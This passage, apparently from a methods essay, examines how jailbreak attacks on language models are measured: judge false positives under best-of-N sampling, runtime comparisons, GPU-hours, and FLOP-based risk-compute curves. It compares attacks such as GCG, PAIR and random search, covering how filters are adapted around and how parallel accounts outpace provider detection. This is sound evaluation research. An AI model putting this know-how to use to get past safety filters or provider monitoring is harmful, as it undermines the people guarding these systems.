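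The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose that a target refuses every time, but the judge wrongly accepts one refusal in 200. With one response per request, the reported ASR would be 0.5%. With 392 responses, it would be 1 − 0.995³⁹² ≈ 86%, even though the attack never worked. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. In practice they probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower the figure. Still, a judge that seems accurate enough for single responses may be useless for scoring the best of several hundred.

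*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. Its researchers had people rate 6,642 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful. The responses came from five kinds of attack on four open models. The raters agreed with the judge on only 1,437, about 22%. The paper prints this percentage beside the wrong count, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which fits the low agreement. Best-of-N was among the attacks that benefited most from false positives.

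The original Best-of-N results are less open to this objection, because Hughes and colleagues read every response that their judge had accepted and removed the false positives. But the program had already stopped at each false positive, so it never used the remaining tries on those requests. Hughes and colleagues think this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to level off, and that more tries might have raised them.

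### Many tries as a realistic threat

Researchers still have good reason to test many responses per request, because a test with a single response would miss most rare failures. An attacker can automate thousands of tries, and the costs reported by Hughes and colleagues suggest that almost anyone can afford a hundred. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, add that a widely used model produces so many responses that even rare failures will occur.

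Whether an attacker could realistically make many tries depends on the target. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that a provider could notice and filter a stream of nearly identical prompts, which would favor an attack that needs only one good prompt. They recommend keeping single-try and many-try results separate, and matching either the budgets or the success rates when comparing attacks.

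A realistic threat model is a reason to give every attack many tries, but it doesn't justify giving one attack 392 tries and another only one. To test GCG more fairly, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using 392 of the 500 prompts it produced during its search and counting a success if any of them worked. The difference could be large. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues added repeated sampling to GCG and similar attacks, success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation. Generating the single response at the end had accounted for less than 0.01% of GCG's arithmetic, so extra responses add relatively little computation.

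Generation Exploitation never changes the request, so it is a form of resampling. Its 89% would have been a good baseline for GCG if GCG had also been given 392 responses.

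## Why runtime tables mislead across closed and open models

Running time is easy to measure, and most readers find minutes easier to understand than queries. But the same attack can take minutes or hours depending on the processor, the software that runs the model and, for a closed target, how busy the provider is.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 attacks and includes a large table of running times. Chouldechova and colleagues took their 160 requests from that paper. The table below gives the minutes that ten of the attacks took to work through all 160. The last column is the published average, and the other two are averages calculated from the times for individual models.

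| Attack | Five open targets | Three closed targets | Published average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTFuzz | 389 | 253 | 338 |
| Generation Exploitation | 341 | Not possible | 341 |
| DrAttack | 546 | 403 | 492 |
| LAA | 686 | 224 | 513 |
| COLD | 578 | Not possible | 578 |
| AutoDAN | 699 | Not possible | 699 |
| PAIR | 784 | 562 | 701 |
| TAP | 850 | 644 | 772 |
| AdvPrompter | 1,324 | Not possible | 1,324 |
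| GCG | 2,162 | Not possible | 2,162 |

Five of the attacks are black-box, so their published averages cover eight models. The other five need access that closed models don't give, so their averages cover only the five open models. Every black-box attack was faster on the closed models, which lowers its published average by 9% to 25%.

This changes the ranking. GPTFuzz has the shortest published time, but Generation Exploitation is 48 minutes faster on the five models common to all ten attacks. LAA, a random-search attack like the one in JailbreakBench, is 65 minutes faster than COLD in the published times but 108 minutes slower on the shared models. PAIR and AutoDAN have almost the same published time, but PAIR takes 12% longer on the shared models.

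### What the minutes include

The open models, with six to eight billion parameters each, ran on a server with two NVIDIA A100 processors, while the closed models ran on their providers' machines. LAA took 915 minutes on Llama 3, one of the open models, but only 281 on GPT-4. Much of this gap probably comes from the providers' faster hardware and software, though LAA also uses different templates for different models, which may account for some of it. Early stopping can't explain the gap, because LAA should have stopped early more often on Llama 3, where it succeeded on 88% of requests, than on GPT-4, where it succeeded on 74%.

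Times on closed models can also be erratic. GPTFuzz took 141 minutes on GPT-4 and 490 on PaLM2, although its success rates on the two were similar. The other four black-box attacks were faster on PaLM2 than on GPT-4. A slow period at the provider might explain the 490 minutes, but a single run can't confirm it.

Even the times for open targets include some waiting for providers, because GPTFuzz, DrAttack, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP all call a commercial model to write or assess prompts. AdvPrompter's time is unusual because it includes training the attacker model.

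Chu and colleagues advise readers to use the table only qualitatively, because traffic limits and other outside factors affected many of the runtimes. They left out a ninth model, DeepSeek-V3, because heavy demand and external attacks had made its service too unstable to time.

Some comparisons in the table are still informative. GCG, COLD and Generation Exploitation ran on the same server against the same five models, without an outside model. GCG took almost four times as long as COLD and more than six times as long as Generation Exploitation. These ratios depend on each method's implementation and budget, but not on how busy a provider was.

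### From calls to seconds

A simple model shows how the same calls can take very different amounts of time. Let l be the latency of a call, the seconds between sending a prompt and receiving the complete answer. If an attack sends w independent calls and all can run at once, they take l seconds in total. If only c can run at once, the calls need ceil(w/c) batches, which is w/c rounded up to a whole number.

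If the attack has D sequential rounds of w calls, each waiting for the results of the last, the total time is about

T ≈ D × ceil(w/c) × l.

Providers may also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. If an attack uses N tokens in total and the account may use R tokens per second, then T can't be less than N/R, however many calls run at once.

Suppose that an attack makes 1,000 calls of 10 seconds each, and that 100 calls can run at once. If the calls are independent, then D = 1 and w = 1,000, and the attack takes

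1 × 10 × 10 = 100 seconds.

If each call depends on the one before, then D = 1,000 and w = 1, and the attack takes

1,000 × 1 × 10 = 10,000 seconds,

or nearly three hours. The bill is the same in both cases, provided that the calls use the same tokens.

A token limit affects only the faster of these two attacks. If each call uses 500 tokens, the total is 500,000. With a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, the independent calls take at least 150 seconds instead of 100. The sequential attack uses only 3,000 tokens a minute, far below the limit.

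PAIR falls between these extremes. It runs 30 conversations, each with up to nine sequential calls (three rounds of three). At 10 seconds per call and with no early stopping, PAIR would take 90 seconds if all 30 conversations ran in parallel and 45 minutes if they ran one at a time. Both versions make the same 270 calls and should have the same ASR.

### Time per request and time per test set

An attack that is slow on one request isn't necessarily slow on a whole test set. Suppose the two 1,000-call attacks each have 100 requests and the same limit of 100 calls at once. The sequential attack can work on all 100 requests at the same time, with one call running for each, and finish in 10,000 seconds. The independent attack runs 100 calls at a time on a single request, finishes it in 100 seconds, and moves on to the next, so it also takes 10,000 seconds for the whole set.

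Dividing by the number of requests gives 100 seconds per request for both attacks, but someone with only one request would wait 100 seconds for the independent attack and nearly three hours for the sequential one. The times in *JailbreakRadar* are totals for the test set, so dividing them by 160 gives the wait for a single request only if the program handled requests one at a time.

### Slow calls in a batch

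The formula also treats latency as constant, but latency varies, and a batch finishes only when its slowest call does. Suppose one call in 100 takes 60 seconds instead of 10. The chance that a batch of 100 contains at least one slow call is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, so the average batch takes about 42 seconds. The ten batches of the independent attack then take about 420 seconds instead of 100. The sequential attack slows by only 5%, because it waits for one call at a time and only 1% of calls are slow.

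A program that starts a new call whenever a slot opens would avoid most of this delay. Two researchers could therefore run the same independent attack on the same service, with the same average latency, and report times that differ by a factor of about three.

### What changes each term

The attack's design largely determines D and w, although early stopping reduces the number of rounds on easy requests. The other terms depend on where the model runs.

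| Term | Open model on the tester's machine | Closed model at a provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls at once (c) | Processor memory, batching and serving software | Rate limits and account tier |
| Latency (l) | Processor, numerical precision, batch size and length of answer | Load on the service, hidden reasoning, retries and length of answer |
| Tokens per second (R) | The most the processor and software can handle | The account's token limit |

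Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each model parameter. With fewer bits, the processor moves less data per token, so the model usually writes faster, though its answers may change slightly. Batching means processing several prompts together, which increases the number of answers per minute but can make each one take longer. The serving software, which loads the model and schedules its work, determines how well the processor handles lower precision and batching.

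On a closed model, the account tier may affect runtime more than the attack does. A customer whose account allows 100 calls at once could finish the independent attack in 100 seconds, while one limited to five would need 2,000. If the service rejects a call for exceeding the limit, the program has to wait and try again. The rejected call produces no answer, so it adds to the runtime but not to the number of target calls.

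Hidden reasoning can take longer than the visible answer. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs three seconds for a 300-token answer. If it first writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the call takes 53 seconds. The amount of reasoning may also vary between prompts, so rewording a request can change the latency.

Runtime also depends on how long researchers allow answers to be. JailbreakBench cuts answers off at 150 tokens by default, while *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 2,048. A model that always reached the limit would take almost 14 times as long to generate its answers with the higher one.

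The time of day may affect an attack's success rate (ASR) as well as its runtime. In a small trial on Grok, a closed model from xAI, Shukla and colleagues found that ASR varied considerably with the model's settings and with factors such as the time of day. They don't separate these influences, so the size of any time-of-day effect is unclear. The possibility is still a good reason to record when each run took place, and to alternate between attacks instead of testing one in the morning and another at night.

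### Where three minutes and ten seconds went

Most of the runtime reported for an attack on a closed model may come from work on the researchers' own machine. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports an average of about 3 minutes and 10 seconds per attack on commercial models, along with approximate times for the parts of an attack.

| Step | Where it ran | Time |
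| --- | --- | --- |
| Three attacker calls | The researchers' NVIDIA A800 processor | 150 seconds |
| Original question | Target's provider | 10 seconds |
| Altered question | Target's provider | 10 seconds |
| Evaluation of the result | Evaluator's provider | 10 seconds |
| Not accounted for | Unknown | 10 seconds |

The local calls make up 79% of the total runtime, and the two target calls only about 11%. If the local model ran five times as fast, the whole attack would take 70 seconds instead of 190, with no change to the target or the prompts. If the target answered instantly, the attack would still take 170 seconds. The headline runtime is therefore a poor measure of how long the closed models withstood the attack.

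The breakdown may also be incomplete. Wang and Wang describe the local model answering the original question before the three calls listed above. A fourth call of 50 seconds would bring the parts to 230 seconds, more than the reported total.

The time and the success rate also cover different numbers of attempts. Wang and Wang made three independent attempts on each question and reported the most harmful successful one. Their average ASR of 83.6% is therefore a best-of-three result, but the time of 3 minutes and 10 seconds is for a single attempt. Three attempts in a row would take about nine and a half minutes.

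### Stopping after one minute

Some researchers use time as the attack budget. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, introduced BEAST, which searches for prompts using the target's token probabilities but doesn't compute gradients. They gave each attack one minute per request on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. On the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna model, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 46% for the best competing attack.

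A limit in minutes allows more work on a faster processor. On one processor, BEAST reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 66% in 10 seconds and 98% in 2.65 minutes. If its speed is proportional to the processor's, a one-minute limit would give an ASR of 66% on a processor six times as slow and 98% on one 2.65 times as fast. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the one-minute version of the attack takes slightly longer on an RTX A5000, which has half the memory of the original processor, so a strict one-minute limit would stop it before it finished.

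The rule works reasonably well for attacks that run entirely on one machine, and Sadasivan and colleagues used the larger card so that the competing attacks would fit. It works less well for PAIR and one version of AutoDAN, because part of their minute went to waiting for GPT-4's API to respond. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that an equitable comparison with these attacks was "not quite feasible".

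Boreiko and colleagues replaced BEAST's one-minute rule in their own comparison because it made the attack "incomparable" with the others. They let BEAST run for longer and reported its compute in FLOPs. Its ASR averaged 10% across ten open models and was 32% on a larger version of Vicuna. BEAST had more computation than under the one-minute rule, so these lower figures don't show that the time limit had favored it. Boreiko and colleagues also used different requests, a different judge and a system prompt telling the models to be safe, any of which could have lowered the ASR.

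### Equal iterations with unequal work

Another approach is to give every attack the same number of iterations and report how long each one takes. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers did this with three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, a study for a 2026 Brazilian security symposium. They gave each attack 500 iterations for each of 18 requests, on a server with one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU.

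AttnGCG is a variant of GCG. The other two attacks, GPTFuzzer (called GPTFuzz in *JailbreakRadar*) and PAPILLON, use GPT-3.5 Turbo to write new prompts. Martignago and colleagues ran the target locally but had these two attacks query it through a web interface, as they would a closed model.

| | AttnGCG | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One iteration | One search step for one request | One template tried on all 18 requests | One prompt tried on one request |
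| Target calls | 18 | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| Requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 1,709 | 16,858 |
| Time | 6 h 26 min | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min |
| Spending on GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0 | $0.47 | $2.70 |
| Successes out of 18 | 1 | 15 | 4 |

An iteration meant something different for each attack. In AttnGCG, it was one step in a gradient search, and the target answered each request only once, at the end. GPTFuzzer collected 500 answers per request, any of which could succeed. PAPILLON could collect up to 500 but stopped at the first success for each request. The comparison is therefore between one attempt and the best of hundreds, as it was in the early comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation.

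Martignago and colleagues describe their results as indicative because they used only 18 requests. The gaps between the attacks are 11 and 3 successes, so one more success or failure would not change the ranking, although they say it could. The bigger uncertainty is whether the ranking would hold for other requests, or if AttnGCG produced more than one final answer.

PAPILLON made fewer target calls than GPTFuzzer but took almost twice as long, probably because it relied so much more on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that every call ran in sequence, that a target call took t seconds in both attacks, and that a request to GPT-3.5 Turbo took a seconds. The totals in seconds are then

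9,000t + 1,709a = 11,327 for GPTFuzzer, and

6,600t + 16,858a = 20,829 for PAPILLON.

The solution is t ≈ 1.1 and a ≈ 0.8. On these assumptions, waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo accounts for about 12% of GPTFuzzer's time and 65% of PAPILLON's. If the provider had been half as fast that day, GPTFuzzer would have taken about 3 hours and 32 minutes, and PAPILLON about 9 hours and 33 minutes. PAPILLON would then have been slower than AttnGCG instead of faster.

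### The same attack in two studies

Chu and colleagues also ran this fuzzing attack on Llama 3.1 8B, again using GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the prompts. They needed 556 minutes for 160 requests, or about 3.5 minutes each. Martignago and colleagues needed about 10.5 minutes per request, so a reader who compared only runtimes might think the Martignago version was three times as slow.

Martignago and colleagues' attack took less time per attempt. Chu and colleagues allowed at most 50 changes per request, compared with 500 iterations for Martignago and colleagues. Dividing each runtime by the number of attempts allowed gives about 4.2 seconds for Chu and colleagues and 1.3 seconds for Martignago and colleagues. Chu and colleagues' figure would be higher if some runs stopped early.

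Part of the difference comes from how the two studies organised the attack. Chu and colleagues attacked each request separately, while Martignago and colleagues tried each new template on all 18 requests, which spread the time spent writing it across those requests. The newer processor, the serving software and the speed of GPT-3.5 Turbo may explain the rest, but readers can't separate these effects using the published totals.

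### What GPU-hours fix

GPU-hours remove one source of confusion, the number of GPUs. Eight GPUs running for one hour use the same eight GPU-hours as one GPU running for eight hours, so running an experiment in parallel doesn't make it appear to use less compute.

Shukla and colleagues give an example on a large scale. They tested 70 known jailbreaks on a set of 11,279 harmful requests. For one jailbreak and one target, generating all the answers took 60 to 80 hours, and judging them took about 30. Taking the upper figure and 14 targets, they estimated that repeating the study would need

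70 × 14 × (80 + 30) ≈ 107,000 GPU-hours.

That is about 12 years on one processor, or 45 days on 100. The study used many processors in parallel, with between 32 and 180 GB of memory, so its elapsed time was far shorter than the estimated 12 years of processor time.

Shukla and colleagues call it a rough estimate, and small changes in the assumptions matter. Using 60 hours instead of 80 would give a total of about 88,000. The paper reports results for 15 targets, and including the fifteenth at the higher rate would raise the total to about 115,000. The models ranged from 270 million to 120 billion parameters, so a single range of hours can't be accurate for all of them.

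The estimate is also for the study, not the attack that Shukla and colleagues proposed. Their attack usually tries one jailbreak per request and learns which ones work, whereas the study needed results for all 70. At the same rates, one pass over the requests would take about 110 GPU-hours per target, compared with 7,700 for all 70 jailbreaks.

### What GPU-hours leave open

The amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the GPU. A recent data-center processor can do many times as much arithmetic in an hour as an older desktop card. Shukla and colleagues' estimate mixes several kinds of processor, so even a precise total would be hard to convert into an amount of computation.

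Software also affects runtime. Judging 11,279 answers took 30 hours, or about 9.6 seconds per answer, even though the judge generated at most 32 tokens for each. That slow pace suggests the processor wasn't handling many answers at once. If it could judge ten answers in the time it took to judge one, the same model could process the same text in three hours.

GPU-hours can also include time when the processor is idle. By the rough calculation for PAPILLON, almost four of its six hours were spent waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo while the local GPU kept the target model loaded. A strict count of GPU-hours would include that wait, which is right for a tester who rents the GPU by the hour but overstates how much computation the attack needs.

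For closed models, GPU-hours measured locally leave out the provider's computation. Wang and Wang's attack used about 0.04 GPU-hours on their own processor, plus an unknown amount at the providers. Adding the providers' response times to the local figure wouldn't give the total GPU-hours, because a provider may run one model across several processors and serve many customers on them at once.

### When elapsed time is the right measure

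Elapsed time is the relevant measure when someone can interrupt the attack. If a provider detects a suspicious account and suspends it after five minutes, the invented attack with 1,000 independent calls has already finished, because it takes only 100 seconds. The sequential attack has completed only 30 of its 1,000 rounds. Run in full, both attacks make the same number of target calls and cost the same, but the provider can stop only the sequential one in time.

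The provider could slow the independent attack by lowering the number of calls an account can run at once. By the timing formula, a limit of 10 instead of 100 would make the attack take 1,000 seconds, and the provider could stop it after about 300 calls. An attacker might get around this limit by opening ten accounts. Extra accounts wouldn't speed up the sequential attack on a single request, because each call has to wait for the previous answer, but they would let the attacker work on more requests at once.

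A runtime is useful for this purpose only if it was measured on the service the provider is defending, with the limits that real accounts face. A time measured on a researcher's own copy of an open model can't show whether an attack would beat a five-minute response. An average can't show this either if it hides a large difference between easy and hard requests. The provider needs to know what share of requests the attack succeeds on within five minutes.

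Developers who test their own models may also care about elapsed time, for instance if a safety test has to finish overnight. They can time every attack on the machines they will actually use, and the fastest one may well be the best choice for them. Another team with a different processor or account tier can't assume that it will get the same ranking, but it can make its own estimate if the developers report the number of sequential rounds and the calls in each. A team that could run ten calls at once, at four seconds each, would expect PAIR's nine rounds of 30 calls to take

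9 × 3 × 4 = 108 seconds.

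## Putting attacks on a common scale of arithmetic operations

Counting FLOPs avoids many of the problems with running time, and it allows a gradient search on one open model to be compared with a rewriting attack that needs three models. Three studies have compared attacks this way, and their results conflict. One found that searching over tokens beats prompts written by language models, while the other two found that prompting takes fewer FLOPs.

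### From parameters and tokens to FLOPs

For each token that a model reads or writes, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass over L tokens through a model with N parameters therefore takes about

2 × N × L

operations. A model with seven billion parameters that processes 100 tokens performs 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 trillion operations, or 1.4 TFLOPs. (Hardware makers use almost the same abbreviation for a trillion operations per second. Here it means a trillion in total.)

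A backward pass, which calculates gradients, takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, or 4 × N × L. In training, it calculates how the result depends on the values entering each layer and how it depends on each parameter, and each calculation takes about as many operations as a forward pass. GCG needs only the first calculation because it changes the prompt, not the parameters. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) counts these input-only gradients separately. Boreiko and colleagues use the full factor of two, and Ehghaghi and colleagues add another 50% for choosing tokens, which makes one gradient computation equivalent to three forward passes. The choice hardly matters, because each step of their GCG also tests 128 candidates with a forward pass each, so the gradient accounts for only 3/131 of the operations.

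The bill for a whole attack is then

2 × (N₁L₁ + N₂L₂ + N₃L₃) + gradient work,

where the three products are for the target, the attacker model and the judge. Unlike a plain token count, this gives more weight to tokens that pass through larger models. A token read by a judge with 70 billion parameters costs ten times as much as one written by a target with seven billion.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out some of the attention computation, which grows with the length of the text but is small for a few hundred tokens. It can also overstate the arithmetic of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral, a common attacker model, has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its arithmetic by a factor of 3.6. Boreiko and colleagues, who used Mixtral for two of their attacks, define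 N simply as the model's size.

Researchers also differ over which tokens to count. Boreiko and colleagues count the target's input and output, while Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula for the target's answer includes only the output. If a template adds 300 tokens to a request, a seven-billion-parameter target uses 4.2 TFLOPs to read them, more than the 3.5 it needs to write a 250-token answer. Leaving out the input therefore understates compute most for attacks with long prompts.

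### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested GCG, PAIR and a template attack on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and repeated the tests on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. They ran all three attacks against nine open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack had at most ten steps per request. After every step, the target model generated an answer and a judge model with 8 billion parameters assessed it. They ran everything with ten random seeds.

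They used these runs to draw "risk-compute curves". Each point on a curve represents a limit on the number of attack steps. The vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within that limit, and the horizontal axis shows the average FLOPs used per request, including failed ones. Once the attack succeeds on a request, no more compute is counted for it. "Compute to 50% risk" is the average FLOPs per request at the lowest step limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If it never reaches half, the figure is infinite.

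To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that each step uses 10 TFLOPs and that, out of 100 requests, 30 succeed at the first step, 15 at the second and 10 at the third.

| Steps allowed | Requests still running at the last step | Average TFLOPs per request | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 17 | 45% |
| 3 | 55 | 22.5 | 55% |

Compute to 50% risk is 22.5 TFLOPs, averaged over all 100 requests. Compute per successful jailbreak is higher, at about 41 TFLOPs, because the requests used 2,250 TFLOPs in total and produced 55 successes. Compute to 50% risk also depends on which step allowances the researchers look at. Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded allowances of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps. With those allowances, the attack in the example would first appear to pass 50% at four steps, with an average of 27 TFLOPs.

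For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the HarmBench results were:

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk | ASR after ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| PAIR | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

GCG needed about 10 times as much arithmetic as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates. Templates reached 50% with the least arithmetic on all nine models. On the models where all three attacks reached 50%, PAIR needed the second least and GCG the most.

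A curve can also show that the ranking of two models changes with compute, which a single success rate hides. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training. PAIR did better against the extra-trained version with little compute, but better against the original with more.

Their second summary figure, average efficiency, is harder to use because its definition and its unit can't both be right. They define it as the area under the curve divided by the greatest average compute, which gives the average height of the curve, a unitless share between 0 and 1. But they report it as risk per TFLOP.

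### Rebuilding one step

The reported figures are easier to judge after working one step by hand. Ehghaghi and colleagues give average lengths of 180 to 320 tokens for the target's answer, 1,800 to 2,200 for the judge's input and 80 to 120 for the text that GCG tests. Taking the middle of each range, and a target with seven billion parameters, the parts are:

- GCG's search: 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 183.4 TFLOPs
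- the target's answer: 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 TFLOPs
- the judge: 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 TFLOPs

A GCG step uses about 219 TFLOPs in total. A template step uses only 35.5 TFLOPs because it involves no search, and the judge accounts for nine tenths of that.

But the reported compute to 50% risk for templates on this model is only 22.8 TFLOPs. Early stopping can't explain the gap, because every request requires at least one answer and one judgment. The choice of midpoints can't explain it either, since the shortest stated lengths still give 31.3 TFLOPs.

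The appendix suggests that the judge's input was much shorter than the main text states. The program cut the request to 1,000 characters and the answer to 1,500 before sending them to the judge. At about four characters per token, that is at most 625 tokens of ordinary English. The judge's instructions add roughly 300 more, for a total well below 1,800. With 1,000 tokens, a template step would take 19.5 TFLOPs, which is below the reported figure.

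The results for the smallest target, with 0.5 billion parameters, suggest an even shorter judge input. Generating its answers takes very little compute, and templates reached 50% risk at 8.2 TFLOPs, which is enough for the judge to process about 500 tokens. The 1,800 to 2,200 may be characters rather than tokens, since that many characters would make 450 to 550 tokens. This is a guess, as the paper doesn't comment on the mismatch, but 500 tokens fits its results far better than 2,000.

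One of the GCG figures is too low for a different reason. On the base version of Tulu 3, a model with eight billion parameters and no safety training, GCG reached 50% risk at 59.3 TFLOPs, although the search in one step should take at least 168. The published algorithm tries the starting prompt before refining it, so a request that succeeds immediately never reaches the search. If the compute was recorded according to that algorithm, the 59.3 figure mostly reflects how readily a model without safety training complies, and is weak evidence about GCG.

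### The judge as part of the attacker's bill

The compute used for judging has a large effect on how much less compute the templates appear to need. The table gives the number of arithmetic operations in one step on the same seven-billion-parameter target under four accounting rules.

| Judge included in the bill | GCG | Templates | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 186.9 TFLOPs | 3.5 TFLOPs | 53 |
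| 8 billion parameters, 500 tokens | 194.9 TFLOPs | 11.5 TFLOPs | 17 |
| 8 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 218.9 TFLOPs | 35.5 TFLOPs | 6 |
| 70 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 466.9 TFLOPs | 283.5 TFLOPs | 1.6 |

The attacks and the target are the same in every row. A team that chose a larger judge to get more accurate success rates would also make templates look less efficient.

Boreiko and colleagues count a judge's operations only if the judge is part of the attack. This rule makes sense for PAIR, whose attacker model uses the verdict on the last attempt to write the next one, so removing the judge would make it a different attack. GCG uses the target's token probabilities to guide its search, and the template attack picks its wrappers at random, so neither needs a verdict to choose its next prompt.

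There is a better argument for counting the judge's operations toward all three attacks. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, the judge's verdict also ends the run, and the low averages depend on ending it early. An attacker who wants to stop early too needs a way to tell when an answer is good enough, but that doesn't require a language model. Many of the attacks that Boreiko and colleagues ran decide when to stop by looking for typical refusal phrases, which takes almost no arithmetic. Someone who wants a particular piece of information can also just read the answer.

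For a template attack, stopping early may not save enough compute to justify running the judge. Generating ten unjudged answers takes 35 TFLOPs, about the same as generating one answer with a 2,000-token judgment. The attacker would then have to read ten answers, which is tedious but adds no computation. For GCG, judging each answer to stop early is worthwhile because a judgment takes much less compute than the next search step.

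An attack's FLOP total should include any judge that steers or stops the attack, counted as the FLOPs of the judge an attacker would actually need. A judge used only to measure the result counts toward the experiment's compute instead. Since people will disagree about what an attacker needs, the most useful report lists the judge's FLOPs on a separate line, so that readers can add or remove them.

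### What larger targets cost

The formula also affects comparisons between models. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version, while templates needed 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against GCG but almost as vulnerable to templates as smaller ones.

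A larger model, though, takes more compute to run whether or not it resists the attack. With a 500-token judge, one GCG step rises from about 21 TFLOPs on the small model to 195 on the large one, a factor of 9. A template step rises only from 8.3 to 11.5, because most of its compute goes to the judge, which stays the same size. Dividing out these increases gives a rough estimate that both attacks took about twice as many steps on the larger model, so most of the difference between the factors of 20 and 2.8 comes from the compute per step.

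The success rates do show some extra resistance to GCG. After ten steps, GCG's success rate had fallen from 99% to 73%, while the rate for templates had fallen only from 99% to 94%. An attacker who must search on the target itself also needs the extra compute, but the attacker may be able to search on a smaller model instead. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B, they succeeded on 15% of the HarmBench requests and 6% of those in JailbreakBench. More steps on the small model soon stopped helping. This attack is weak, but the compute needed for its search doesn't depend on the target's size.

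### Token search in front

Boreiko and colleagues also used FLOPs to compare attacks, but under a filter that rejects prompts containing unlikely pairs of neighbouring tokens. They added the filter because strings found by token search often look like gibberish. They ran five attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 HarmBench requests. Every model received Llama 2's safety instructions as a system prompt, the text it reads before the user's message.

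The table gives average success rates without the filter, and with the filter after they had adapted each attack to get past it.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | Random token changes inside a prepared template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Token changes guided by gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Recombines prepared prompts and has Mixtral rewrite them | 22% | 19% |
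| PAIR | Mixtral writes and revises prompts | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Adds tokens that the target itself considers likely | 10% | 10% |

The paper describes random search as the best attack on both success and FLOPs, and concludes that token search significantly outperforms attacks based on language models. GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten targets but had a much weaker lead over AutoDAN, which did better on four.

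Boreiko and colleagues also used FLOPs to compare defences. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, random search succeeded 90% of the time with no filter, at a median of 34,200 TFLOPs. Their filter cut success to 62% and raised the median to 51,700. A second filter, which scores each prompt by the probability the target model assigns to it, also cut success to 62% but raised the median to 234,000, because the attacker has to run the target to check every candidate. Boreiko and colleagues consider this a drawback because it only makes the second filter look stronger, since a researcher with a limited budget would give up before finding attacks that still exist.

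Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, treat increasing the compute an attacker needs as a legitimate aim of defence. Both views are reasonable. A 4.5-fold increase would stop an attacker who was already near the limit of their compute, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who doesn't know how much compute attackers have. A method that gets past the same filter with less compute could also cancel the increase.

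### Prompting in front

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four kinds of attack by FLOPs, across target models of several families and sizes: prompt optimisation, rewriting by a language model, repeated sampling, and genetic methods, which combine and mutate prompts. It found that attacks based on prompting tended to use compute most efficiently, and that misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other harmful content.

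They fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's success as compute increased. In its usual form, this is

S(C) = M × (1 − e^(−C/k)),

where C is the compute spent, M is the ceiling that success approaches, and k sets how quickly it gets there. At C = k, the attack has reached 63% of its ceiling.

Separating an attack's ceiling from its speed helps explain how two studies can rank the same attacks differently. Suppose attack X has a ceiling of 40% and k = 100 TFLOPs, and attack Y has a ceiling of 90% and k = 1,000 TFLOPs.

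| Compute per request | Attack X | Attack Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 TFLOPs | 25% | 9% |
| 500 TFLOPs | 40% | 35% |
| 1,000 TFLOPs | 40% | 57% |
| 3,000 TFLOPs | 40% | 86% |

X is the more efficient attack up to about 585 TFLOPs, and Y is better above that. Two studies with compute budgets on opposite sides of that threshold would therefore get opposite rankings, even with no measurement error.

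A saturating exponential may suit some attacks better than others. In repeated sampling, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tries, and Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a power law. An exponential fitted to the early part of such a curve would level off too soon and underestimate the ceiling.

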